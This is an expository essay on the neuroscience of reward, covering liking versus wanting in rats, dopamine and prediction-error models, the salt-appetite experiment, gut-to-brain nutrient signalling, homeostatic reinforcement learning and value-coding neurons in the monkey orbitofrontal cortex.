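Steiner described the facial reactions of human infants to tastes in the early 1970s, and Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren soon adapted the test for rats, according to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*. In the version used by Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, a pump delivers a millilitre of solution over one minute through a thin tube implanted in the rat's mouth. A camera films the mouth from below by means of a mirror, and an observer later counts the rat's movements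 in slow motion. The movements fall into three classes:

- Hedonic ("liking"): rhythmic tongue protrusions, tongue protrusions to the side and licking of the paws.
- Aversive ("disgust"): gapes, headshakes, chin rubs, face washing and flailing of the forelimbs.
- Neutral: ordinary mouth movements and letting the solution drip out.

Each gape counts as one reaction. Rhythmic tongue protrusions count once for every two seconds they last, and paw licks once for every five, so that long bouts don't dominate the score. *The Good and Bad Differentially Encoded within the Subthalamic Nucleus in Rats* found that rats made more tongue protrusions as the sugar concentration rose from 4% to 32%, and none in response to bitter quinine.

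The rat makes no choice, because it receives the solution whatever it does and is offered no alternative. Researchers can even test animals that are unable to eat by themselves. Choices play a small part in calibrating the measure, since researchers label the reactions to sugar "hedonic" partly because rats prefer sweet foods. But newborn babies and apes react to sweet and bitter tastes in similar ways, which supports the same labels without any choice data.

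### Separating liking from wanting

Many neuroscientists once thought that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. If so, a rat without dopamine shouldn't like sugar. Berridge and Robinson tested this by injecting 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. They analysed the 12 that refused all food throughout the tests and had to be tube-fed to survive. Eight of these rats had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, the larger part of the striatum, and three of the eight had lost more than 99% in both the neostriatum and the nucleus accumbens.

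The 12 rats wouldn't take a step to get sugar, but they still liked it. They showed as many hedonic reactions to it as healthy rats did, and like healthy rats they reacted more to a stronger solution. Their reactions to quinine were also normal.

These reactions might have been reflexes, unaffected by evaluation elsewhere in the brain. To test this, Berridge and Robinson gave eight of the rats a new sweet drink three times, and after each drink injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The rats' reactions to the drink changed from mostly hedonic to mostly aversive, as in healthy rats. Animals whose forebrain has been disconnected from the brainstem can't learn this change, so the forebrain was still influencing the reactions. The evidence is weaker for the most severely depleted rats, because there were only three and one kept reacting to the drink with pleasure.

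The experiment also shows that rats can learn a new dislike with almost no dopamine in the striatum. Dopamine therefore can't be the only signal animals use to learn how good or bad something is.

Raising dopamine increases motivation. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reviews studies in which rats with raised dopamine ran more eagerly towards sweet rewards, ate more and worked harder for food, but did not reliably show more hedonic reactions. Berridge and Robinson describe an especially clear case, in which Berridge and Valenstein electrically stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, a region that controls eating. The rats ate avidly while the current was on, but their hedonic reactions to food did not increase, and if anything they showed more disgust. An observer who relied on how much the rats ate would have concluded that stimulation made food taste better.

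Other chemicals do change liking. Morphine injected into the shell, the outer part of the nucleus accumbens, increases hedonic reactions to sweet tastes and reduces aversive ones. The effect is strongest in small areas called hedonic hotspots. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* maps another hotspot in a neighbouring part of the striatum. The researchers injected 0.2 microlitres of a drug on each side of the brain and gave the rats weak sugar water 25 minutes later. An opioid drug, the brain chemical orexin and a drug that inhibits neurons each increased liking there.

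Animals can even want an object that hurts them. In *Wanting what hurts*, researchers stimulated neurons in the central amygdala when rats touched a rod that gave them electric shocks. The rats then repeatedly climbed over a barrier to reach the rod and sought out smells and sounds associated with it. The researchers suggest that the rats were attracted to the rod itself, not the shocks, which may have hurt as much as ever.

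### The salt experiment

In all these cases, researchers altered the brain directly. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, instead changed rats' bodily needs, creating a conflict between what the rats had learned about a cue and how much they wanted it.

They trained 12 rats with three metal levers, each of which came out of the wall with its own sound. After one lever appeared, a pump squirted 9% salt water into the rat's mouth. This was about three times as salty as seawater and reliably made the rats gape. The second lever was followed by pleasant sugar water, and the third by nothing. The rats didn't have to press any of them. They soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

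After at least 50 pairings of lever and taste, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that made their bodies respond as if they were short of sodium. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been short of sodium before. The next day, the levers appeared again, but no solution followed.

The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it within a few seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more active or more interested in levers. More than 80% of the rats also made hedonic mouth movements towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, though they had nothing in their mouths to taste.

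The researchers let the rats taste the salt water again only after this. Hedonic reactions to it were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day, and disgust reactions fell by more than half. Several days later, when the rats' sodium levels had returned to normal, the salt lever lost most of its attraction. The rats hadn't tasted the 9% solution since the day of the test, so they hadn't relearned that it was disgusting.

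### Why a stored value can't explain it

In temporal-difference learning, a cue's stored value changes only when the animal experiences a prediction error. Suppose the salt water has a reward of −1 in normal rats and +1 in salt-depleted rats, the learning rate is 0.5, and we ignore discounting. After 50 pairings, the lever's value is about −1. Becoming salt-depleted overnight doesn't change this value, so the rats should still avoid the lever in the morning.

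If the rats then tasted the salt water, the error would be 1 − (−1) = 2 and the lever's value would rise to 0. A second taste would raise it to 0.5. The lever should therefore become attractive only after the second taste, but the rats approached it before the first. Presenting the lever without salt couldn't explain this either, because learning that nothing bad follows can raise a negative value towards zero but not above it.

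If the lever counted as a new situation with its own value when the rat was salt-depleted, as a defender of stored values might argue, that value would start near zero. The rats should then have ignored the lever, as they ignored the one that wasn't followed by anything.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula for such cases. They keep the learned values but let the state of the body adjust the reward associated with a cue at the moment the animal meets it:

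motivational value of a cue = adjusted reward + γV(next)

The adjustment depends on a number κ (kappa). It is 1 when the animal's state is the same as during training, higher when an appetite has grown and lower when the animal is full. There are two versions:

adjusted reward = κ × r

adjusted reward = r + log κ

When κ is 1, both versions leave r unchanged and the formula reduces to the ordinary learned value. The first version can increase or reduce a positive value, but it can't make a negative value positive, because κ is always positive. Explaining the salt result therefore requires the second version. If the salt lever's r is −1 and log κ is 2, its motivational value becomes +1 at once, with no new learning.

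Zhang and colleagues could have let κ be negative instead, but that would reverse the order of the options. If three salt solutions are worth −1, −2 and −3 to a normal rat, multiplying by −1 would make the most disgusting one the best. Adding 4 gives 3, 2 and 1, so all three become attractive and the mildest is still the best.

They used the first version to explain the effects of amphetamine, which raises dopamine. Rats learned that one cue led to a second cue, which led to sugar. Only the second cue comes immediately before the sugar, so κ multiplies the reward at the second cue but not at the first. With a reward of 1, γ = 0.9 and κ = 2, the second cue's value doubles from 1 to 2, while the first cue's stays at 0.9. The researchers recorded from the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. As the formula predicts, amphetamine mainly increased the neurons'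 response to the second cue, not to the first cue, which was the earliest predictor of sugar, or to the sugar itself.

An earlier version of the salt experiment used tones instead of levers. Once the rats were depleted, the same region responded to the salt tone at least as strongly as to the sugar tone, again before they had tasted salt while depleted.

The formula describes these results better than it explains them. Nobody measured κ independently of the rats' response to the cue, so a researcher can choose whatever value fits. Zhang and colleagues also need a separate κ for each appetite, because salt depletion made the salt cue attractive without affecting the sugar cue. To apply the right κ, the brain must remember that this lever leads to a salty taste, which a stored negative value for the lever would not record.

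### Values worked out from present need

Prediction-error theorists can use the same memory to explain the result without κ. In a model-based system, an animal remembers which outcomes follow which events and works out their values when it needs them. A depleted rat could remember that the lever leads to salt, value salt according to its current need and find the lever attractive.

Robinson and Berridge agree that the rats must have used a memory of this kind, but they disagree with models that require an animal to learn from experience how good an outcome is in a given state. These rats had only ever found the salt water disgusting. If a model-based system explains the rats' behaviour, it must include some built-in way of judging a remembered taste by the body's current need.

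Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which such a system apparently didn't guide all of a rat's actions. Salt-depleted rats had to taste salt in that state before they would perform actions that had previously earned them salt. In other studies, they did press a lever that had been distinctively paired with salt. Robinson and Berridge think this is because a distinctive cue can become attractive in itself, whereas a decision based on remembered results depends on how good those results were. If they are right, the same rat could be drawn to a salt cue while its deliberate choices gave no sign that it wanted salt.

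It is less clear that dopamine causes the change. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after strong activity. The combination of the salt lever and sodium depletion raised Fos more than fourfold in the midbrain area that contains many dopamine neurons, and much more in parts of the nucleus accumbens. But Fos does not measure dopamine release. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens left rats' appetite for salt intact, although that experiment didn't test their attraction to a cue.

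Dopamine does respond to the need for salt. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, squirted salt water into rats' mouths and found that it prompted appetitive behaviour only in salt-depleted rats. Dopamine release followed a similar pattern. As the depleted rats received enough concentrated salt to meet their need, both responses dropped abruptly, dopamine just before behaviour. This might mean that dopamine affects how rats react to the taste, contrary to the usual separation of wanting from liking. Alternatively, dopamine and behaviour might both respond to the rats' recovering sodium levels, with dopamine responding slightly faster.

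### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

When a lever signals that food is about to arrive in a tray, some rats, called sign-trackers, approach the lever, while others, called goal-trackers, go to the tray. Neither behaviour affects whether the food arrives. In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011) used this difference to separate wanting a cue from knowing what it predicts.

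The study used two lines of rats after 20 generations of selective breeding. One line consistently became sign-trackers and the other goal-trackers. Each trial presented a lever for eight seconds, followed by food. The two groups learned their responses at the same rate, so the lever was an equally good predictor for both. But when the rats could poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear, without food, the lever was a stronger incentive for the sign-trackers.

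Flagel and colleagues measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens in five rats from each line. In sign-trackers, the response to the lever grew over six sessions and the response to food shrank, as prediction-error theory predicts. In goal-trackers, the response to food stayed the same and the response to the lever did not grow significantly. Ordinary rats that developed one behaviour or the other showed the same two patterns.

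The researchers also gave rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors during seven training sessions, then tested them without it. The sign-trackers behaved as if they had never been trained, but the goal-trackers went to the food tray as readily as if they had never had the drug, so they had learned despite it. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* later found that rats do need one family of dopamine receptors, D1, to learn goal-tracking. Blocking the other family, D2, made rats goal-track less, but there was no evidence that it impaired their learning. Dopamine is therefore probably less important for learning to goal-track than for learning to sign-track, but it still plays a role.

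Goal-trackers pose a problem for calculating reward from dopamine. If we ignore discounting, the reward when food arrives is the prediction error plus the value the rat expected. Suppose a goal-tracker's dopamine response to food stays at 1 throughout training, while its visits to the tray suggest that its expectation has risen from 0 to 1. The calculation then gives the same food a reward of 1 at the start and 2 at the end.

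*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) describes models that reconcile the results with prediction-error theory. In these models, sign-trackers rely mostly on stored values. Dopamine errors update these values, which make the lever attractive. Goal-trackers rely more on a model of which events follow which, learned from a different kind of error.

This explanation implies that sign-trackers should be slow to notice when a reward loses its value. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports such a difference between sign-trackers and goal-trackers, though *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* notes that Derman and colleagues have contested it. The salt experiment also fits poorly with the explanation. Robinson and Berridge had classified most of their rats as sign-trackers or goal-trackers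 beforehand, and both kinds were immediately attracted to the salt lever. Sign-trackers that depended on stored values should have avoided it.

### Dopamine as both a lesson and a push

In 2003 Samuel McClure, Nathaniel Daw and Read Montague proposed that incentive salience was already part of prediction-error theory. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the "wanting" triggered by a cue is the value that the animal has learned for that cue. The animal learns these values from dopamine prediction errors, which also bias its actions towards high-value situations. The proposal accounts for much of the ordinary evidence, including the gradual loss of interest in food when a drug blocks dopamine. But it treats "wanting" as a stored value, so it can't explain the salt experiment.

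Hennig and colleagues also combine the two theories, but link the animal's response to both the value and the prediction error. In standard models, a mouse licks in anticipation of water because it has learned that a cue is valuable, so dopamine can affect licking only through learning. Hennig and colleagues reanalysed recordings from several laboratories to see whether dopamine also affects licking immediately.

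In 14 fully trained mice, the dopamine response to an odour varied from trial to trial, although the odour always meant the same thing. The mice licked more on trials with a larger response (average correlation 0.33). The researchers then simulated thousands of learners. Simulated licking correlated more strongly with the same trial's prediction error when it depended directly on that error than when it depended on value. In the real data, the same-trial correlation was positive in every study they examined.

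But if a mouse smells the odour more clearly on some trials, its dopamine and its estimate of value could rise together, and the higher estimate might cause the extra licking. Hennig and colleagues therefore looked at the intervals between trials, when there was no odour. Licking increased in the quarter of a second after a spontaneous peak in dopamine. This didn't happen in one phase of the experiment, in which a second odour signalled extra water, so dopamine seems to prompt licking only in some circumstances. That may be why Coddington and colleagues saw no change in licking when they stimulated dopamine neurons during a tone.

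In the best model in the reanalysis, dopamine both changes what the mouse learns and immediately affects how much it licks. This supports the view that dopamine motivates as well as teaches. But it doesn't explain the salt experiment unless the prediction error includes a value calculated from the rats' current need. If the salt lever had only its stored value of −1, it would produce a negative error and push the rats away.

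The result also makes anticipatory licking a less reliable check on dopamine recordings. Researchers often treat licking as separate evidence of how much reward an animal expects. If dopamine directly increases licking, dopamine and licking will tend to change together even when the expectation hasn't changed.

### How far to trust taste reactions

The taste-reactivity test doesn't require choice, but it still relies on behaviour. Even animals with only a working brainstem gape at bitter tastes and lick at sweet ones, and few people would infer that such animals feel pleasure. Berridge and Robinson reply that in an intact animal the reactions change with hunger, drugs and learned aversions, and that some of these changes require the forebrain. The brainstem may produce the movements while the forebrain influences which ones occur, much as the spinal cord helps to produce walking that the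 brain has started. The reactions are therefore good evidence of how the brain evaluates a taste, but they don't establish that the evaluation is conscious.

Another worry is that the movements are themselves small choices, since licking helps a rat swallow and gaping helps it get rid of what is in its mouth. The test would then measure willingness to eat, not liking. The rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus are good evidence against this, because they ate more while showing no more signs of liking and, if anything, more signs of disgust.

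A more serious limitation is the scale. Six tongue protrusions indicate more liking than three, but there is no evidence that they indicate twice as much, and the total depends partly on researchers' decision to count in two-second and five-second units. The test also covers only things that an animal can taste, so it can't place sugar, warmth, company and money on a common scale, as economists can by using choices.

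### Which one is the reward?

In reinforcement learning, r reflects what has just arrived, and the agent learns from it. Liking fits the first part of this description well. Rats in the salt experiment still showed hedonic reactions to sugar after dozens of trials in which a lever had signaled it, whereas a prediction error would have faded. Their reactions to salt also changed with their need for it. But none of these experiments shows that the animal learns from liking. Phasic dopamine does drive learning, as the stimulation experiments show, but it usually tracks prediction errors rather than r, and the rats without dopamine still learned a new dislike. This is another difficulty for Schroeder's definition of reward.

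Wanting is the weakest candidate for r, because it attaches to the cue as much as to the reward and can change before the reward arrives. Zhang and colleagues equate it with decision utility, the utility that choices reveal. A measure of wanting might help predict what an animal will choose, but would seldom show that the choice was a mistake. A measure of liking can show this, as it did when stimulated rats ate food they liked no better than before.

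Rolls's theory, set out in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, holds that genes specify certain goals, such as a sweet taste, and that the same specification makes an animal work for the goal and enjoy reaching it. On this view, there is no need to choose between wanting and liking. This would be an efficient design, and natural appetites such as hunger and salt depletion do raise both together. The clearest conflicts between wanting and liking come from electrodes, toxins and drugs. In a healthy animal, it may therefore make little practical difference which we call the reward. It matters much more for people with addictions, who, according to Zhang and colleagues, may intensely want a drug that they neither enjoy much nor expect to enjoy.

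## Hunger, thirst and nutrient signals as the source of reward

Recordings of dopamine neurons don't show where the brain gets the reward, r, which is the question Nathaniel Daw raised. The best candidates for r are the circuits that register what food and drink do for the body. The salt experiment suggests this, because the salt water became attractive to the rats when only their bodies' need for salt had changed.

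### Sugar without sweetness

Most of the dopamine experiments delivered rewards to the mouth. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) tested whether the brain also registers what happens after swallowing. They used mice that couldn't taste sweetness because they lacked a protein that taste cells need. According to Scitizen's *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling* (2008), the mice drank sugar water on one side of the cage and plain water on the other, in half-hour sessions on alternate days. They were indifferent at first but came to prefer the sugar side. When both sides then offered plain water, they drank almost entirely from the side where the sugar had been. Sucralose, a sweetener without calories, produced no such preference.

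The researchers also sampled dopamine in the lower part of the striatum. Dopamine rose after both sugar and sucralose in normal mice, but only after sugar in the sweet-blind mice. Reward therefore seems to reach the dopamine system by at least two routes, one from taste and one from the effects of nutrients after swallowing.

De Araujo and colleagues thought the second route responded to calories, but later work suggests that it responds to a particular molecule. In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) gave mice one bottle of glucose and one of artificial sweetener, at concentrations the mice found about equally attractive. Within 48 hours, the mice were drinking almost nothing but glucose. They also learned to prefer a glucose-like molecule that provides no energy, but not fructose, which does.

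A mouse that drinks the glucose look-alike gets the signal that glucose produces but not the benefit, which complicates the idea that reward is whatever benefits the body. The drink is rewarding if r is the signal that teaches the mouse, but choosing it is a mistake if r is the benefit.

### From the gut to dopamine

Tan and colleagues traced the glucose signal from the intestine through the vagus nerve to a small region of the brainstem. Cutting the nerve eliminated the brainstem's response. When they blocked the output of the sugar-responsive brainstem neurons, the mice still preferred sweet drinks to water but never learned to prefer glucose to the sweetener. In another experiment, mice chose between two flavoured drinks, the less sweet of which contained a drug that activated these neurons. Over two days, their preference for that flavour rose from 18% to 61%.

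Han (2018), in *A Neural Circuit for Gut-Induced Reward*, used light to activate the vagus nerve's sensory neurons from the gut. This stimulation released dopamine and made mice prefer flavours and places paired with it. According to Scientific American, the mice also repeatedly poked their noses into holes to trigger it. Only stimulation of the right branch of the nerve had these effects. Mount Sinai's *Gut Branches of the Vagus Nerve Are Essential Components* (2018) associates the left branch with fullness. But Tan and colleagues found that similar proportions of neurons on the two sides respond to glucose, so if only the right side carries reward, it is unclear what the glucose signal on the left is for.

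Nutrient signals may also reach the brain by routes other than the vagus nerve. *Learning of food preferences* lists several studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons had cut the nerve below the diaphragm. The hypothalamus is involved as well as the brainstem. In *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, sweet-blind mice without one type of hypothalamic neuron chose the sugar side 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Two control groups chose it 70% and 79% of the time, though only one of these differences was statistically significant.

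In *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication*, Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025) found that glucose in the intestine also activates the frontal cortex, through the vagus nerve and dopamine. In *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events*, Onimus, Arrivet and colleagues (2026) attribute to the nerve a broad role in controlling dopamine. *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors* describes animals that could still learn to work for a reward after surgery to cut the nerve, but completed fewer trials. This suggests that the nerve's signals affect motivation as well as learning.

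### Water in the mouth, the gut and the blood

The mouth detects water immediately, but water takes about ten minutes to start diluting the blood. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, used this delay to study the two events separately. They imaged individual dopamine neurons while thirsty mice drank for five minutes. During licking, 22% of the neurons became more active. About ten minutes after the mice started drinking, when the bottle had already been removed, a second wave of activity began in 39% of the neurons.

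The second wave depended on rehydration. It didn't occur when mice drank a salt solution that dehydrated them, but it occurred when the researchers pumped water directly into the stomach. Injecting water raised the neurons' activity and injecting strong salt solution lowered it, and these changes tracked the concentration of the blood.

Some dopamine neurons responded to liquid food while it was in the gut, and others responded later. Tasting food or water released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and several other regions. Nutrients in the gut released it mainly in the amygdala, and absorbed water released it in the midbrain. Recording only from the nucleus accumbens would have missed most of the later signals.

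Grove and colleagues found that the hydration signal reaches dopamine neurons through the hypothalamus. Activating the neurons that drive thirst made sated mice drink eagerly. It barely changed dopamine activity before water arrived, but it made the response to water larger than usual. Thirst therefore seems to adjust how strongly dopamine neurons respond to water. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* reports that hunger, whether natural or artificially induced, similarly adjusts dopamine responses to cues.

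To test whether mice learn from the delayed signal, Grove and colleagues connected a drinking spout to a pump. Each lick of one flavour sent water into the stomach, and each lick of another sent salt solution. The mice learned to prefer the flavour that came with water. They didn't learn this if the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons from the tenth minute to the sixtieth, after the drinking finished.

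In this experiment, taste was a cue for rehydration, much as the light was a cue for juice. The dopamine response to a drop of juice on a monkey's tongue may therefore already include a prediction of the juice's effect on the body. If so, treating that response as r would mean counting some of V as reward.

The delayed response looks more like r than like a prediction error. The mice had drunk water all their lives, so they had every opportunity to learn that it would rehydrate them, yet the response was still there. But perhaps they couldn't predict an event so far ahead. With the discount factor that Campbell and colleagues estimated, a benefit ten minutes away would have almost no value now. The brain must either discount much more slowly or use some other mechanism to connect a taste with its effects.

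### Reward as relief from need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define r by what an outcome does for the body. They object that behaviourists say animals seek reward and then define reward as what animals seek. Their own theory starts with the body's set points, the levels at which it tries to keep quantities such as temperature and blood glucose. They call the distance from the set point "drive", and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces it:

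r = drive before − drive after

Suppose the set point for water is 10 and drive is the squared distance from it. The reward for drinking two units then depends on the starting level.

| Water level before | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same drink is worth five times as much at level 4 as at level 8, and it becomes a punishment at level 10. The value of the salt water also changed sign. Zhang and colleagues needed an extra term to explain that change, but in this theory it follows from the definition of reward. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to dopamine responses in animals that need salt.

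Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises these rewards, discounted over time, also minimises its discounted drive. Such an agent may move away from a set point to avoid a larger deviation later. In an experiment they cite, rats were given a distinctive cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the rats learned to counteract the cooling. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal.

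Digestion is slow, so Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste to estimate how much an outcome will reduce drive. They cite a study in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered it to the stomach. Grove and colleagues found that mice can still learn to prefer a taste that accompanies water in the stomach.

### What bodily measurements leave open

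In principle, a researcher could use this theory without observing any choices. They could measure the animal's current state with blood tests and infer the set point from the level to which the body returns after a disturbance. They could then tell whether a drink would bring the animal closer to the set point.

The size of the reward, however, depends on how drive grows with distance. If drive equals the distance, two units of water give a reward of 2 at both level 4 and level 8, so the reward doesn't depend on how thirsty the animal is. If drive is the distance cubed, the reward is 152 at level 4 and 8 at level 8. Keramati and Gutkin allow a range of exponents, restricted to those that reproduce known behaviour, such as hungry animals working harder for food and animals avoiding risky options. The evidence about risk comes from animals' choices, so the published theory isn't fully independent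 of choice.

The theory must also combine different needs. One form it allows raises the distance for each need to the fourth power, adds the results and takes the square root. An animal at water level 4 that has eaten enough then gets a reward of 20 from the drink, as before. If it is also six units short of food, the drink is worth only 11.5. If we added the squared distances instead, hunger would not change the drink's value. The formula also doesn't determine how many units of missing glucose matter as much as one unit of missing water, and the obvious way to find out is to let a hungry and thirsty animal choose.

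Keramati and Gutkin propose that the rarer a bodily state is for a species, the higher its drive. A researcher could then calculate drive without a choice test by recording how often healthy animals are in each state, although these frequencies partly depend on when the animals choose to eat and drink.

Even knowing the drive function wouldn't resolve the ambiguity about shaped rewards. Suppose one animal is rewarded by relief, as in the table, while another is instead penalized at every step by a tenth of its remaining drive. When the water level rises from 4 to 6, the first animal's reward is 20 and the second's is −1.6. With a discount factor of 0.9, these rewards differ by a shaping term whose potential is minus the drive. After training, the two animals make the same choices and have the same prediction errors. Blood tests therefore can't show whether drinking is rewarding or only reduces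 a penalty.

The theory can at least imply that an animal is choosing against its reward, as when it keeps eating beyond its set point. But Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for taste to explain why animals overeat very tasty food. With a bonus of 5, two more units at level 10 are worth 1 instead of −4, so overeating becomes rewarding. If researchers estimate the bonus from how much the animal eats, they can no longer use the theory to show that it eats too much.

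### Goals without a known set point

Keramati and Gutkin say their theory applies only to rewards that the body regulates, and that extending it to social rewards and novelty remains a major challenge. The theory can partly explain why people value money, because money could acquire value by predicting food and shelter. Wanting a stranger's approval or the answer to a puzzle is harder to explain this way.

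In *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield extend the idea of a set point to goals. They suggest that animals compare their current state with a desired one and try to reduce the distance between them. A runner who aims to cover 10 kilometres could then get the same rewards as the thirsty animal, including 20 for going from the fourth kilometre to the sixth. But a researcher couldn't find the target of 10 with a blood test, and would have to ask the runner or see where the run ends.

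*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) asks how an agent might choose its goals. In the simplest version of the model, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its current goal and nothing otherwise. It selects goals by the total prediction error it expects from pursuing them, with later errors discounted. This total equals the value the agent would obtain minus the value it currently predicts.

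Suppose an agent has mastered one goal and correctly values it at 0.9. Another goal is impossible, and the agent correctly values it at 0. The agent values a third goal at 0.2 but could obtain 0.6 by pursuing it. The expected errors are 0, 0 and 0.4, so the agent pursues the third goal until it has learned what that goal is worth. The rule favours goals that are neither too easy nor too hard.

Gershman relates this to children's play. In one experiment, children told to fetch a box of stickers walked straight to it. When told to play, most followed a spiral path marked on the floor. They had adopted a different goal, so an observer who assumed that only the stickers were rewarding would be wrong to call the longer route a mistake.

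Gershman also discusses pigeons that chose an option giving half as much reward as the alternative when coloured lights signalled in advance whether the reward was coming. He suggests that they may have underestimated the option's value, so that it kept producing pleasant surprises, or positive prediction errors. If such errors are themselves worth pursuing, the choice was not necessarily a mistake, even though it yielded less reward.

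If Gershman is right, r changes with the agent's goal, so researchers can't measure it once and assume it stays the same. He notes that treating the agent's internal condition, such as hunger, as part of the situation always restores a fixed reward function. If the agent sets its own goals, the situation would have to include the current goal, which researchers would still need to identify. Gershman hasn't yet turned the framework into a practical algorithm, and he leaves open whether dopamine helps select goals. He proposes testing this in animals, for instance by stimulating their dopamine neurons.

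## Value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex and in brain scans

Thirst can explain why a monkey wants a drink, but not why it prefers grape juice to apple juice. Neuroeconomists have looked for signals of the value of such goods mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, where many neurons respond to an offer before the animal receives anything.

### An exchange rate between juices

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that some neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex encode the subjective value of the goods on offer and of the good chosen. Bhandari (2020), in *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices*, describes this as the first concrete evidence of a calculation that economists proposed in the 18th century. The monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts, and the researchers used the choices to work out an exchange rate. In an example from Harvard University's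 *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007), one unit of grape juice is worth three of apple because a monkey offered one unit of grape or three of apple chooses each half the time.

Researchers estimate the exchange rate by fitting a curve to all the choices in a session. Shi, Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, used this formula:

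chance of choosing B = Φ(a₀ + a₁ × log(amount of B ÷ amount of A))

Φ turns any number into a probability, with Φ(0) = 50%. a₁ measures how consistently the monkey chooses, and the exchange rate is e^(−a₀/a₁). If a₁ is 4 and a₀ is −4.39, the monkey takes apple juice 5% of the time when offered twice as much of it as grape, 50% when offered three times as much, and 88% when offered four times as much.

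The exchange rate puts both juices on one scale. Padoa-Schioppa and his colleagues sort many of the neurons into three groups. Offer value cells follow the value of one of the juices, chosen value cells follow the value of whatever the monkey picks, and chosen juice cells indicate which juice it picks. With values in drops of apple juice, the first two groups should follow these numbers:

| Offer | Usual choice | Value of grape offer | Value of apple offer | Chosen value |
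|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 1 apple | Grape | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 grape or 6 apple | Apple | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 grape or 3 apple | Grape | 6 | 3 | 6 |

A chosen value cell should respond equally to the last two offers, even though the monkey gets different amounts of different juices. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad also found that the responses didn't depend on which side of the screen an offer appeared on or which way the monkey had to move, so the cells probably don't just represent a planned movement.

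This procedure uses choices twice. The exchange rate in the table comes from choices, and labeling a cell a "chosen value cell" requires knowing what the monkey picked and how much the pick was worth by that exchange rate. Identifying an offer value cell depends less on choices, because the cell's response can be compared with a count of drops. But a count of grape drops alone can't show how much apple juice they are worth.

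Researchers can also estimate the exchange rate from the neurons. If a chosen value cell fires six more impulses per second for each extra drop of grape juice and two more for each extra drop of apple, its exchange rate is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. Shi and colleagues confirmed that exchange rates calculated from single cells correlate strongly with those from choices. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a cell with a very different ratio would fit the label "chosen value" poorly. Still, the neural estimate could differ from the one based on choices.

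### Neurons that disagree with choices

Shi and colleagues used such differences to look for mistakes. They studied two monkeys over 241 sessions, randomly mixing trials where two offers appeared together with trials where they appeared one after the other, so thirst and boredom affected both kinds equally. When the offers came in sequence, the monkeys chose less consistently and favoured their preferred juice more than when the offers appeared together. They also favoured whichever offer came second.

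The monkeys' choices alone can't explain why they favoured the second offer. Perhaps juice seemed more valuable when it came second, or perhaps the monkeys valued both offers correctly and then compared them badly. Shi and colleagues found no systematic difference in how 128 offer value cells responded to a juice when it came first or second. The bias correlated weakly with the activity of chosen value and chosen juice cells, which they think carry out the comparison. They conclude that the monkeys compared the offers incorrectly.

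The monkeys' stronger preference for their favourite juice in sequential trials brought the neural measure into more direct conflict with their choices. Suppose a monkey's choices imply that a drop of grape juice is worth three drops of apple when the offers appear together, but four when they appear in sequence. Shi and colleagues calculated the neural exchange rate from 52 chosen value cells during the sequential trials. It matched the choices the monkeys made when the offers appeared together and differed from the choices they were making at the time, so by this measure they were giving up value in the sequential trials.

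Shi and colleagues suggest that this bias came from second thoughts. The amounts were no longer on the screen by the time the monkey could respond, so if it had forgotten its decision, it might have chosen the better juice regardless of the amount.

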